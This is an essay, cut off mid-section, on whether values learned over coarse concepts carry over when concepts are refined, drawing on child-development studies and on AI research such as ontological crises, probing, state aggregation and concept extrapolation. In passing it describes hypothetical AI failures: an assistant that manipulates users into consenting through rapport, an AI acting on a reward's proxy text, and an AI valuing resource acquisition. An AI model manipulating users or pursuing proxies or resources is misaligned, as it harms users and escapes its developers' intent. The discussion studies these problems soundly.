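# Do values learned over coarse concepts carry over when the concepts are refined? Evidence from children and from neural networks

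## What does it mean for a value to rest on a coarse concept?

Children begin to like, fear and approve of things well before they can classify those things as an educated adult would. Developmental psychologists have studied for about a century how children's everyday concepts of life, death, animals and people change, and a largely separate group of researchers has studied how moral judgements and feelings develop. Few researchers in either group have asked what happens to an attitude when the concept it rests on changes. The same question now comes up for neural networks, the learning systems behind chatbots, because developers train them in stages, and a network can acquire a preference in one stage and learn finer distinctions among its inputs in another.

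A four-year-old girl might think that anything that moves by itself is alive. To her, dogs, the wind and clouds are alive, but trees are not. She also cares about living things and does not want anyone to hurt them. A few years later, she knows that trees are alive and clouds are not. She may now care about trees, she may still care about clouds, or she may do neither.

The girl is invented, but her way of sorting is common. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016), in *Theories of Development*, report that preschoolers often explain being alive as moving or being active, and often say that the sun and the wind are alive but plants are not. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described this pattern in the 1920s. According to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, he considered children's animism (their habit of treating lifeless things as alive) more a matter of feeling than of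 theory: the children believed that the sun and moon took an interest in them.

### Values, concepts and the link between them

A value, or evaluative attitude, is a lasting tendency to treat something as good or bad. It shows in judgement, feeling or choice, and researchers usually have to pick one of these to measure. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) had 151 children aged 4 to 10 place 24 pictures of people, animals and parts of the environment on a circle with three levels of moral concern. The placements show roughly how much each child cares about each thing pictured.

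*Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) defines a concept as a unit of mental representation about the size of a single word, such as "animal", "alive" or "weight". A concept's core properties explain its other properties, which are peripheral. A coarse concept groups together things that later, finer concepts separate. Refinement is a change in concepts, or in a network's internal activity, that lets the learner draw distinctions it could not draw before. A value learned over a coarse concept transfers if it still governs judgement or behaviour after the refinement.

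A value rests on a concept when the learner applies the value to a thing because they class the thing under that concept. Convincing the girl that a beetle is a wind-up toy should change her attitude if she cares about it because it is alive, but not if she cares because her father told her to leave beetles alone.

A value can seem to rest on a concept when it doesn't. Some researchers had argued that young children who object to burning a forest must already have a basic grasp of what a living thing is. Villarroel (2013), in *Environmental judgment in early childhood*, tested both the concept and the value in 118 Basque children aged 4 to 7. Each child said whether a tree and some flowers were living things, then chose the worse act in each of two pairs: stepping on a flower or picking one's nose, and carving a tree trunk or eating soup too fast. The share who classified both plants correctly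 rose from 34% in the youngest group to 79% in the oldest. Guessing would give 25%, and the youngest group did not do reliably better than that. The share who judged damaging the plant worse in both pairs barely changed, from 60% in the youngest group to 63% in the oldest.

Villarroel compared different children at different ages, and two pairs of pictures are a weak measure. Still, children seem to make the judgement before they have the concept of a living thing, so it probably does not rest on that concept. Villarroel suggests that it rests on emotion and sympathy. Having heard adults say not to pick the flowers would explain it equally well.

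### Kinds of conceptual change

Carey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conceptual change, and folk biology, the everyday understanding of living things, supplies an example of each.

In differentiation, one concept becomes two or more. A preschooler's "not alive" covers what adults separate into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Carey's *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988) reports that her daughter Eliza, then three, found it funny that statues were not alive but you could still see them. Eliza's dead grandfather was not alive either, and nobody could see him. When Carey explained that tables and chairs are never alive and so cannot die, Eliza agreed that this was funny too, because you can see tables and chairs. Other preschoolers, asked to name things that are not alive, named George Washington, monsters and fairies, but not furniture.

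In coalescence, two concepts become one. Preschoolers think of animals as beings that act and of plants as inert natural things, rather like rocks. By about age 10, or 7 or 8 according to later estimates, children have merged the two into a single concept of living thing.

The central feature of a concept can also change while the word stays the same. A four-year-old boy told his mother that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats, but that worms have "short worms". For him a baby was a small, helpless creature, so a small worm didn't count, because it is no more helpless than a big one. Older children understand a baby as an animal's offspring, and its smallness and helplessness as consequences of that.

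Coalescence by itself draws no new distinction, but Carey and colleagues hold that all three kinds of change happen together across a whole family of concepts. The invented girl shows why, since she can't group trees with dogs until she stops using movement as her test, and that change removes clouds from the group. Conceptual change in this sense is also more than learning facts. Carey and colleagues cite a study of adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs reasoning but spares language and factual learning. These adults knew about as many facts about animals as an ordinary 12-year-old, yet none had the understanding of life and death that ordinary children reach by 6.

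Some refinements are much less disruptive because they leave the original concept intact. A two-year-old who cannot tell collies from poodles will learn to, and Carey points out that the concept "dog" can play the same role afterwards. A child who loves dogs can therefore go on loving them. By contrast, no adult concept covers both the dead and the inanimate, so once a child separates them, it is not obvious what an attitude to the "not alive" should apply to. Theorists of artificial agents call the general form of this problem an ontological crisis.

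Showing that a child's concept has changed is harder than these examples suggest, partly because a coarse use of a word can be mistaken for a coarse concept. In *Naming Practices and the Acquisition of Key Biological Concepts*, Anggoro, Waxman and Medin asked English- and Indonesian-speaking children to sort pictures by what is alive, what can die and what grows. By age 6, children most commonly grouped plants with people and animals when sorting by "die" and "grow", but their sorting by "alive" was mixed. At 9 it was still mixed among the English speakers, while over 80% of the Indonesian speakers included plants. The English word "animal" sometimes includes people and sometimes doesn't, and Anggoro and colleagues suspect that English-speaking children use "alive" to name people and animals together. A child who denies that a tree is alive may therefore still know that it belongs with the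 things that grow and die.

A child can also know a distinction but rarely use it. Betz and Coley (2020), in *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology*, studied 452 New England children aged 6 to 10. In the larger of their two studies, the children sorted pictures of plants and animals twice. The first sort showed which grouping came to mind most easily, and the second showed what other grouping the child could produce. Children who grouped by shared habitat first were more likely to use habitat when guessing which species shared a new property. Being able to group by habitat did not by itself predict using it in these guesses. If values work the same way, an attitude could stay attached to an old concept for years because the new one seldom comes to mind.

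### What can happen to the value

Suppose the girl's old concept, things that move by themselves, splits into animals and moving things that are not alive, such as clouds. Her concern may carry over to both groups, so that she cares about dogs and clouds as before. It may carry over to only one, most likely the animals. It may stay tied to the old surface cue, visible movement, whatever she now believes about life. She may base it on a new reason, for instance that living things need food and water and can die, and then it should extend to trees. Or she may lose the concern.

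Four test cases can separate these outcomes, if she originally cared about whatever she saw moving and about nothing else.

| Fate of the value | Sleeping dog | Drifting cloud | Motionless cloud | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts inherit it | cares | cares | cares | does not care |
| Animals alone keep it | cares | does not care | does not care | does not care |
| It stays with visible movement | does not care | cares | does not care | does not care |
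| She reorganises it around being alive | cares | does not care | does not care | cares |
| She loses it | does not care | does not care | does not care | does not care |

Real children will give less clear answers, and the table is useless without two other measurements. Researchers need to measure the girl's attitude before the change, because otherwise a lost value looks the same as one she never had. They also need to check, with questions unrelated to caring, that she now tells animals from clouds. If she cares about the dog and both clouds, she may have carried her concern over to both parts, or she may still think that clouds are alive. Even an apparent loss should be interpreted with some caution, since old concepts can persist in adults alongside newer ones.

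When a concept is split, sometimes only one part should keep the original response. Many researchers have reported that young children confuse death with sleep. Once children can tell the two apart, it makes sense for them to fear only the sleeping jaguar, not the dead one. In *Children's understanding of death as the cessation of agency*, Barrett and Behne (2005) tested this distinction with children aged 3 to 5 from Berlin and from Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They used model animals to show a lion or jaguar either going to sleep or being shot by a hunter, then asked questions such as "Could it hurt you?" By age 4, children in both places generally said that the dead animal could not move, notice things or do harm, but that the sleeping one could. Barrett and Behne asked what the animal could do, but did not measure whether the children were afraid of it.

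### How language models learn, and how to look inside them

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its representation of an input is the internal activity that encodes it, in practice a long list of numbers. Researchers treat a model as having a concept when its representations separate things that fall under the concept from things that do not.

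*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, taught the models to predict text on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of selected or synthetic text to improve their mathematics, code and general knowledge. A further stage trained them to handle long documents.

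Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it on example answers. In preference optimisation, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train it on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers with high reward scores more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to score answers. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it may retain preferences from pretraining.

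The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Olmo 3's midtraining text already included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. For the study of values, the project's most useful feature may be that its developers released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use these to question the model as it was at an earlier stage, whereas they can't go back and interview a seven-year-old at age four.

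A model's values show in its choices, scores or answers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two models pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which task the model carried out, and used these choices to compute how strongly each model favoured each task. They then looked for an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context. For example, an evaluative representation would encode that ice cream is good, whereas a descriptive one would encode that it is cold.

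Gilg and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier or predictor that detects a distinction in a network's internal activity. In the notation of *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a probe computes Wh + b, where h is the network's list of numbers for an input, W is a set of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit W and b on labeled inputs and test the probe on new ones, without changing the network. Gilg and colleagues' probes predicted the models' preferences for unseen tasks with correlations of about 0.87 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect.

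A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Gilg and colleagues therefore also intervened in one of the models, pushing its internal activity along the probe's direction for one task and against it for the other. As they varied the push from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%, which is good evidence that the direction affects the model's choices.

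Other probe results have proved fragile. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, first reported that a linear probe on a small model's activity picked the reply people preferred in 84.5% of pairs. With added controls on the same model and data, the figure fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Surviving training and surviving a change of concept

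Whether a value survives later training is a separate question from whether it survives a change in the concept it rests on. If a girl still cares about clouds at seven because nobody has told her that they are not alive, her attitude has lasted, but no refinement of the concept has tested it. Likewise, a model can keep a preference through a million new training examples that do not involve the relevant distinction. It can also lose a trained behaviour during later training that was not aimed at removing it, which researchers call wash-out, even though its concepts have not changed.

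Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether directions found inside a pretrained model still work after post-training. They fitted a probe for true and false statements on the pretrained version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to two post-trained versions. On all six test sets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe fitted directly on those versions. The direction associated with refusing a request transferred much less well. Adding the fully post-trained model's own refusal direction to its activity made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Post-training therefore largely preserved the distinction between true and false statements but substantially changed the direction that produces refusal. Du and colleagues did not look for a concept that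 had split into finer ones during post-training, so the study doesn't show whether values carry over when concepts are refined.

To answer this question, researchers would need a probe that cannot separate two kinds of input at an early checkpoint but can at a later one, along with the model's choices about both kinds at both checkpoints. Even then, a linear probe might miss a distinction that the network encodes nonlinearly, so an apparent refinement could be a change in how the network encodes a distinction it already had.

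## Is there a rule for carrying a value over to finer concepts?

Nobody has found a general rule. There are several proposals, and they disagree even about the girl and her clouds.

The most explicit rule comes from the theory of artificial agents. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which gives a number to every possible state of the world in the agent's model, or ontology. If the agent replaces its model, the function no longer applies to anything. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and a quantum model may not include them at all. An agent that switches to such a model cannot plan until it has translated its goal.

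Defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, avoids the problem because these stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

### Mapping new states onto old ones

De Blanc's procedure applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

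The agent looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over the old states. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state)

To choose φ, de Blanc requires that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. This takes a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and after translation the two models should expect the same observations. The agent therefore picks φ and ψ to make this total as small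 as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only when the two are identical. The two observation terms follow de Blanc's verbal description, because the matrices in the printed formula do not have matching sizes.

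In a small version of the girl's case, her only action is to look at one thing after another, each picked at random and independently of the last. Her old model has two states, "alive" and "not alive", each with probability 1/2, and she expects alive things to move and all others to keep still. Her new model has four states, animal, cloud, tree and stone, each with probability 1/4, and she expects animals and clouds to move.

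Let φ translate animals and clouds as "alive", and trees and stones as "not alive". Let ψ translate "alive" as animal or cloud with probability 1/2 each, and "not alive" as tree or stone with probability 1/2 each. Every term in the total is then zero. For a cloud, for example, φ gives "alive", the old model predicts that the next thing is equally likely to be alive or not, and ψ turns this into 1/4 for each of the four kinds, which is what the new model predicts. Zero is the lowest possible total, and no other φ reaches it, because any other φ would give her wrong expectations about what moves. If she used to value alive things at 1 and everything else at 0, she now values animals and clouds at 1, and trees and stones at 0.

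So she still cares about clouds and not about trees. Her reasons for caring don't affect this result, because the quantity that the procedure minimises doesn't include the utility function.

The procedure gives an arbitrary answer when the old distinction makes no difference to what she expects to see. Suppose she looks at photographs, in which nothing moves. Both models then predict stillness every time, and the total is zero for any φ that translates two of the four kinds as "alive" and the other two as "not alive", with ψ to match. Of the six such translations, one has her value animals and trees, and another has her value clouds and stones. The total is also zero for a φ that translates everything as "alive" or "not alive" with equal probability, which gives all four kinds a value of 1/2. She can't use the word "alive" to choose among these translations, because de Blanc requires φ to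 depend only on the structure of the models and not on how their states are labelled.

De Blanc's example has a milder form of the same problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for φ by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and makes small improvements until it finds no more. The search ended at several solutions. In the best of ten runs, φ translated the new right end as the old right end, so the agent still goes there, as most people would expect. But it translated the new middle cell as the old second cell with probability 0.503 and as the old third cell with probability 0.496.

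This is harmless for an agent that cares only about the right end. But an agent that had valued the old third cell at 1 and the others at 0 would now value the new fourth cell at 1 and the middle cell at 0.496. The middle cell gets about half the value only because it resembles two old cells about equally, not because anything about the corridor makes it half as good.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is computationally impractical for large models, and suggests finding out how humans reinterpret their own values in such cases.

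### When does a crisis happen, and when is translation safe?

Some agents may never have an ontological crisis. A commenter in an online discussion of the problem considered an agent whose prior (its starting probability for each hypothesis it can entertain) and utility function are both written in one ontology. New observations can only shift the agent's probabilities among hypotheses stated in that ontology. The agent will either model quantum physics in its old terms or become more and more confused, but its utility function will always apply.

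I think the right response is to accept this for agents of that kind.

 

Its goal could still diverge from what its designers intended, since they wrote it for a world of atoms. The objection also does not apply to neural networks whose later training changes their representations. It does not apply to children either, if Carey and colleagues are right that some preschool concepts, such as the one covering both the dead and the inanimate, have no adult equivalent.

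In other cases, the old concept can always be expressed in terms of the new ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) compare two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but may explain the observations with different hidden variables. They prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of whichever variable the second agent uses if and only if the first agent's variable meets two conditions. First, separate parts of the observations must be independent of each other given the variable, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. Second, each part must be enough by itself to determine the variable. This is necessary because the second agent might use one part of the observations as its own hidden variable, and the first agent's variable would then have to be a function of that part.

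Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You can tell the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, one chunk tells you nothing more about another. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent may therefore have a better chance of carrying its goal over than it seems, provided its old and new models agree about the observations. The girl's early concept of being alive meets the conditions less well, because if it depends on movement, she can't apply it from a glimpse of a sleeping dog.

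The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. It guarantees only that the agent can recover the old concept from the new one, and doesn't establish whether the agent should keep valuing things according to the old concept.

### Inheriting an average

In reinforcement learning, a simpler version of the problem has a right answer. An agent can save computation by treating several states as one, which is called state aggregation. Here, the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with rewards discounted by a factor α for each step of delay.

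Suppose an agent does not distinguish calm dogs from nervous ones. Living with a calm dog brings it a reward of 1.2 a day, living with a nervous one brings 1.0, and α is 0.9. The true values are 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12 and 1.0/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent weights the two kinds equally, it values "dog" at 11.

When it learns to tell the two apart, each can start with a value of 11. *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes algorithms that do this. They split a region of states once the statistical uncertainty about its value is smaller than the error that grouping the states together could cause. Each new region inherits the original region's estimates. It also inherits the count of past visits, which probably makes the inherited value slower to correct.

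Li and Bertsekas (2025), in *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, limit how wrong such a value can be:

|J*(i) − J̃(i)| ≤ ε/(1 − α)

J*(i) is the true value of state i, J̃(i) is its value under aggregation, and ε is the largest difference in true value between any two states in the same group. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved the bound in 1996 for non-overlapping groups, and Li and Bertsekas extend it to overlapping ones. They state it for costs, but it works the same way for rewards.

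In the dog example, ε is 12 − 10 = 2, so the bound is 2/0.1 = 20, while the actual error is 1. Li and Bertsekas themselves call the bound conservative. The smallest possible maximum error here is 1, because a single number has to represent both 10 and 12. According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), aggregation can multiply this unavoidable error by at most 2/(1 − α), which is 20 here.

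The inherited value is much worse when the group contains both good and bad things. Suppose calm dogs bring a reward of 1 a day, dogs that bite bring −1, and nine dogs in ten are calm. The true values are 10 and −10, but the agent learns a value of 8 for "dog". After the split, both kinds inherit that 8, which is off by 2 for calm dogs and by 18 for biting dogs because it comes mostly from calm dogs.

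The bound also assumes that the agent learned each group's value from members of that group. Li and Bertsekas give a counterexample with two states in separate groups, where each group takes its value from the state in the other group. Each group has only one member, so ε is zero, but both values are wrong. Similarly, a child who has learned about sharks only from cartoons has learned their value from things that aren't real sharks.

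All of this depends on rewards that determine each state's true value. The agent that overrates biting dogs will learn of its mistake from the rewards it receives. The girl has no such signal for what clouds deserve. She could reasonably start by giving both parts of the old concept the old value, but she can't use the bound to work out how far off she might be.

### Keeping several candidates

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes that an agent in this position should not settle on one answer straight away. Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when the features that a goal relies on stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness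 and the decay of the brain. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart, and the patient can be walking the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings.

Concept extrapolation means extending an old concept to a new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Sometimes only one extension is plausible. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong gives energy before and after relativity as an example of clear continuity. But the everyday idea of temperature in "it feels hot today" led to two concepts, the quantity in physics and the feeling of warmth.

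Armstrong describes a toy case in which an AI is rewarded for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. At first the smile and the word always appear together, so the AI doesn't need to distinguish them. Once the AI can change the text, Armstrong argues, it should generate several candidates for what the reward was about, in this case the smile and the word, and have some way of choosing between them. Experiments on ambiguous training goals have tested which candidate a network follows when it isn't told how to choose.

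The list of candidate features depends on what the learner sees later. Armstrong's example is a set of images with one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People notice two features that could explain the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would explain it just as well, so there are hundreds of candidates. Images with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, which makes those two features the useful candidates. Similarly, the animals the girl knew best may all have moved, eaten and had faces. Clouds move but don't eat or have faces, so they make movement a separate candidate.

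The agent could choose among the candidates by asking people, or by working out what they would say under conditions they consider ideal. It could also take the most likely candidate at each point, or start with people's preferences about their own preferences and fit the rest around those. Armstrong does not know which will work best. It is easy to construct toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, usually because there are too many candidates and a wrong choice does too much harm. Until the question is settled, an agent can at least avoid actions on which the candidates disagree. For example, the girl could be kind to dogs and leave clouds alone, and she would lose nothing by doing so.

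Armstrong puts everything from a repainted car to a scientific revolution on a single continuum, which is a drawback for studying refinement. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will probably misclassify a white cat, even though its concepts have not changed. The error would show that it had been using colour all along. With death, too, medicine first produced new cases, and the concept changed in response. A failure on a new case is therefore not evidence that a value failed to survive refinement.

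Asking people has its own difficulty, which *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) illustrates with the example of consent. Developers might train an assistant to get the user's consent, meaning explicit approval, before it does anything important. Later the assistant becomes able to build emotional rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. Consent has split into explicit approval and a choice free of manipulation. Spizzirri argues that new preference data will not fix this, because people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems right if the developers only ask whether the user consented. They could also describe the two cases side by side and ask people which one matters, though the answers may then be new judgements rather than reports of what people valued before. This would not trouble Armstrong, who denies that there is a true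 essence of human value to find.

### What the value was always about

Another answer is that the value never needed translating. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words such as "water" and "gold" refer to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people apply them to, even if nobody knows what that nature is. Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. On this view the liquid is not water, and it was not water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference.

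If values work like this, someone who cares about living things has always cared about whatever turns out to be alive. When the girl learns that trees are alive and clouds are not, she corrects a mistake about what her value covers without changing the value itself. De Blanc's procedure gave the opposite result in the example above.

The argument is strongest when the original samples share one hidden nature. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, so chemistry alone cannot settle which of them someone who loved jade should go on loving. The girl's samples, which included dogs, the wind and clouds, have even less in common. One could reply that dogs were the central samples and clouds were errors, but then the answer depends on which samples we choose, and the theory of reference does not determine that choice.

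Experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil suggest that children come to think about animal kinds in roughly the way Kripke and Putnam describe. According to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, Keil told children a story about a raccoon that gradually came to look exactly like a skunk, black with a white stripe, and had glands implanted that made it smell like one. In another story, a tire became a shoe. He then asked the children what each thing was now. Children readily accept that the tire has become a shoe, but tend to insist that the animal is still a raccoon.

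Keil's kindergartners often said that the animal had become a skunk, and children grew more resistant to this conclusion over the early school years. In other tasks, though, younger children looked past appearances. Four-year-olds who were told that a dolphin-like shark was a fish usually inferred that it breathes as other fish do. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* cites an experiment about a kangaroo that grows up among goats, in which preschoolers consistently expected it to be good at hopping and not at climbing. So young children may already believe that an animal has a fixed inner nature, but think that a thorough enough operation can change it.

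Children do not extend this way of thinking to everything. With artifacts, they consider what the maker intended. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) describes a finding that four-year-olds shown a key that looked like a spoon tended to go by its maker's label rather than its looks. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented social group. The 4- and 5-year-olds attributed the group's shared traits to upbringing. The older children inferred an inner essence when the traits were biological and upbringing when they were cultural. A child may therefore have an attitude to a social group without believing that the group has a hidden nature to which the attitude could apply.

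More importantly, Keil measured how children classify the animal, not how they feel about it. A child might insist that it is still a raccoon but no longer want to go near it because it now smells like a skunk. Among adults, *Water Is and Is Not H2O* reports that chemists and laypeople conceive of water differently. Kripke and Putnam could accept this, since their claim is about what the word refers to. But a person's attitude toward a thing may well depend on how they conceive of it, and then a shared reference would not be enough to keep the attitude stable.

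### Simplicity against the values one already has

In *Value systematization*, AI researcher Richard Ngo expects that as an agent learns, it will come to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and overrides others. Similarly, a child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

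Ngo sees this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning keeping the values and goals one already has. The girl's concern for dogs, cats and beetles could become a concern for everything that is alive, or for everything that can suffer. Both rules are simpler than a list of animals, and under both she would stop caring about clouds. Only the first covers trees, and simplicity may not be enough to choose between them. What counts as simple also depends on the concepts she already has, so she cannot adopt the second rule before she has some idea of suffering.

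Values can also become narrower. If an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and money is the only resource in its later training, then valuing money would earn just as much reward. If valuing money is also simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Ngo suggests that in neural networks, conservatism could come from the fact that training changes them in small steps, and simplicity from training's known tendency to favour simple solutions. He agrees that the idea is speculative.

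Suppose an agent cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake, and a simple principle W covers all three. A commenter on *Value systematization* objected that the agent has no reason to start valuing W instead. W is a useful shortcut, but the agent should keep checking it against X, Y and Z. Similarly, if someone wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, learning what the whole machine does gives them no reason to want anything else, as long as they were right about the gear and the wish doesn't conflict with anything else they want.

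Ngo accepts much of this, but replies that few values are so well defined. People who live by several moral rules often have no procedure for resolving conflicts between them, and may not be able to say what counts as a lie. A broader principle settles such cases, but changes some of the original rules. Even with the gear, if it repairs itself by replacing its atoms, its owner will eventually have to decide what makes it the same gear, and "whichever gear drives the piston" may be the easiest answer.

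On this account, conflict and vagueness should predict which values change. The girl's love for her own dog can survive everything she later learns about biology, because she never has to decide what it applies to. Her concern for living things is more likely to change, because she will eventually have to decide whether it applies to trees.

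## Do children's moral judgements follow when the concept behind them is refined?

Psychologists who study moral development have sometimes asked the same child both what an act counts as and how bad it is. Children only gradually learn to draw, or to use, three of the distinctions these psychologists have studied: between lies and honest mistakes, between deliberate and accidental harm, and between equal shares and only roughly equal ones. Their moral judgements follow a different pattern in each case.

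Most of these studies compare children who differ in age or in some skill. A few experiments provide stronger evidence by changing what the child does or attends to and testing whether the judgement changes.

### Lies and honest mistakes

Adults usually call a false statement a lie only if the speaker means to deceive someone. Piaget reported in 1932 that young children call any false statement a lie, and think it worse the further it is from the truth. If that is right, young children condemn a coarse category that includes honest mistakes, and they may or may not go on condemning those mistakes once they stop calling them lies.

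In 1983 the psychologists Candida Peterson, James Peterson and Diane Seeto showed videotaped stories of deliberate lies and other false statements to 200 people in five age groups, from 5-year-olds to adults. The youngest used the word "lie" most broadly, and its use narrowed gradually with age. Condemnation of lying also weakened with age. About nine in ten 5-year-olds said lying is always wrong, but fewer than a third of 11-year-olds did.

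The narrower definition can't explain this, because excluding honest mistakes makes lying easier to condemn without exception and should have led more of the older children to say "always". They had probably also learned that some deliberate lies are kind or harmless. McGill University's *The truth about lying* (2016) describes research in which older children's judgements of both lies and truths depended more on whether they thought the statement would harm anyone. Children's definition of lying and their moral judgement of it both change during these years, so comparing age groups doesn't show whether one change causes the other.

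Young children can often tell lies from truths. *Lying and Truthfulness* (Bussey, 1992) compared preschoolers, whose average age was 4.9 years, with second and fifth graders. The preschoolers correctly identified about 70% of lies and truthful statements, and the older children identified almost all of them.

In 1984, Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner studied children's use of the word "lie" separately from their moral judgements of the speaker. In their stories, a speaker who has been misled unknowingly passes on something false. Many young children understood that the speaker was mistaken and meant to tell the truth, but still said that he had lied. However, they didn't condemn him for it, because they judged how good or bad he had been by what he intended.

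These children said that the honestly mistaken speaker had lied but did not judge him bad, so their evaluation did not depend on what they called a "lie". The simplest explanation is that they already distinguished mistakes from intended falsehoods but used "lie" for both, much as English-speaking children may know that trees grow and die while denying that they are "alive". When such a child later learns to use "lie" only for intended falsehoods, they have no reason to change their opinion of honest speakers. A researcher who had asked only "Is this a lie?" and "Is it bad to lie?" would have wrongly concluded that the child used to condemn mistakes.

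Children's moral judgement of a false statement does seem to depend on their understanding of other minds. The standard measure is the false-belief test, in which someone moves an object while a character is away, and the child has to say where she will look for it. Most children pass between about 4 and 5. D'Esterre, Rizzo and Killen (2019), in *Unintentional and intentional falsehoods*, tested 122 children aged 4 to 10 and found that those with a better understanding of others' beliefs judged unintentional falsehoods more mildly. Some children go on condemning an honest but false claim as they get older, for example when it makes another child lose their share of something. Their reasons tend to shift from lying to carelessness, so they can still condemn the claim after they stop classifying it as a lie.

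Vendetti (2019) found that identifying lies was related to understanding that someone can hold a false belief, whereas judging and punishing lies was related to a harder skill, understanding what one person thinks another person believes. This complicates the claim that children always evaluate lies correctly before they learn to label them correctly, but it fits the idea that identifying and evaluating lies rest on partly different abilities. These findings are correlations, and older children tend to be better at all of these skills.

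### Harm done by accident

Piaget also asked children to compare a child who makes a large ink stain by accident with one who makes a small stain on purpose. Younger children thought the large stain was worse, while older children thought the small one was. Many researchers have since found the same general shift from judging by outcome towards judging by intention. They disagree about whether the child's moral concepts change or the child only gets better at working out what people know and want.

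In *The accidental transgressor* (2011), Killen, Mulvey and colleagues built a false belief into the moral story itself. A child recycles a classmate's bag without knowing that it contains a cupcake the classmate wants. The researchers asked 162 children, aged about 3½, 5½ and 7½, what the child in the story believed and intended, and how wrong the act was. Children who didn't grasp the false belief were more likely to say that the child had meant harm. In a second experiment with 46 children, those who didn't grasp it were also more willing to accept punishment of the transgressor. Children did not credit the accidental transgressor with good intentions at high rates until they were 7 or 8.

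A child who fails to see that the transgressor was mistaken may be applying the ordinary rule, that harming people on purpose is wrong, to a case they have misread. Learning about false beliefs would then correct the child's understanding of the case without changing the value. But the study can't establish that false-belief understanding causes the difference in moral judgements. As *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* points out, passing a false-belief test also takes general skills such as holding back an obvious answer, and those skills could help with the moral question too.

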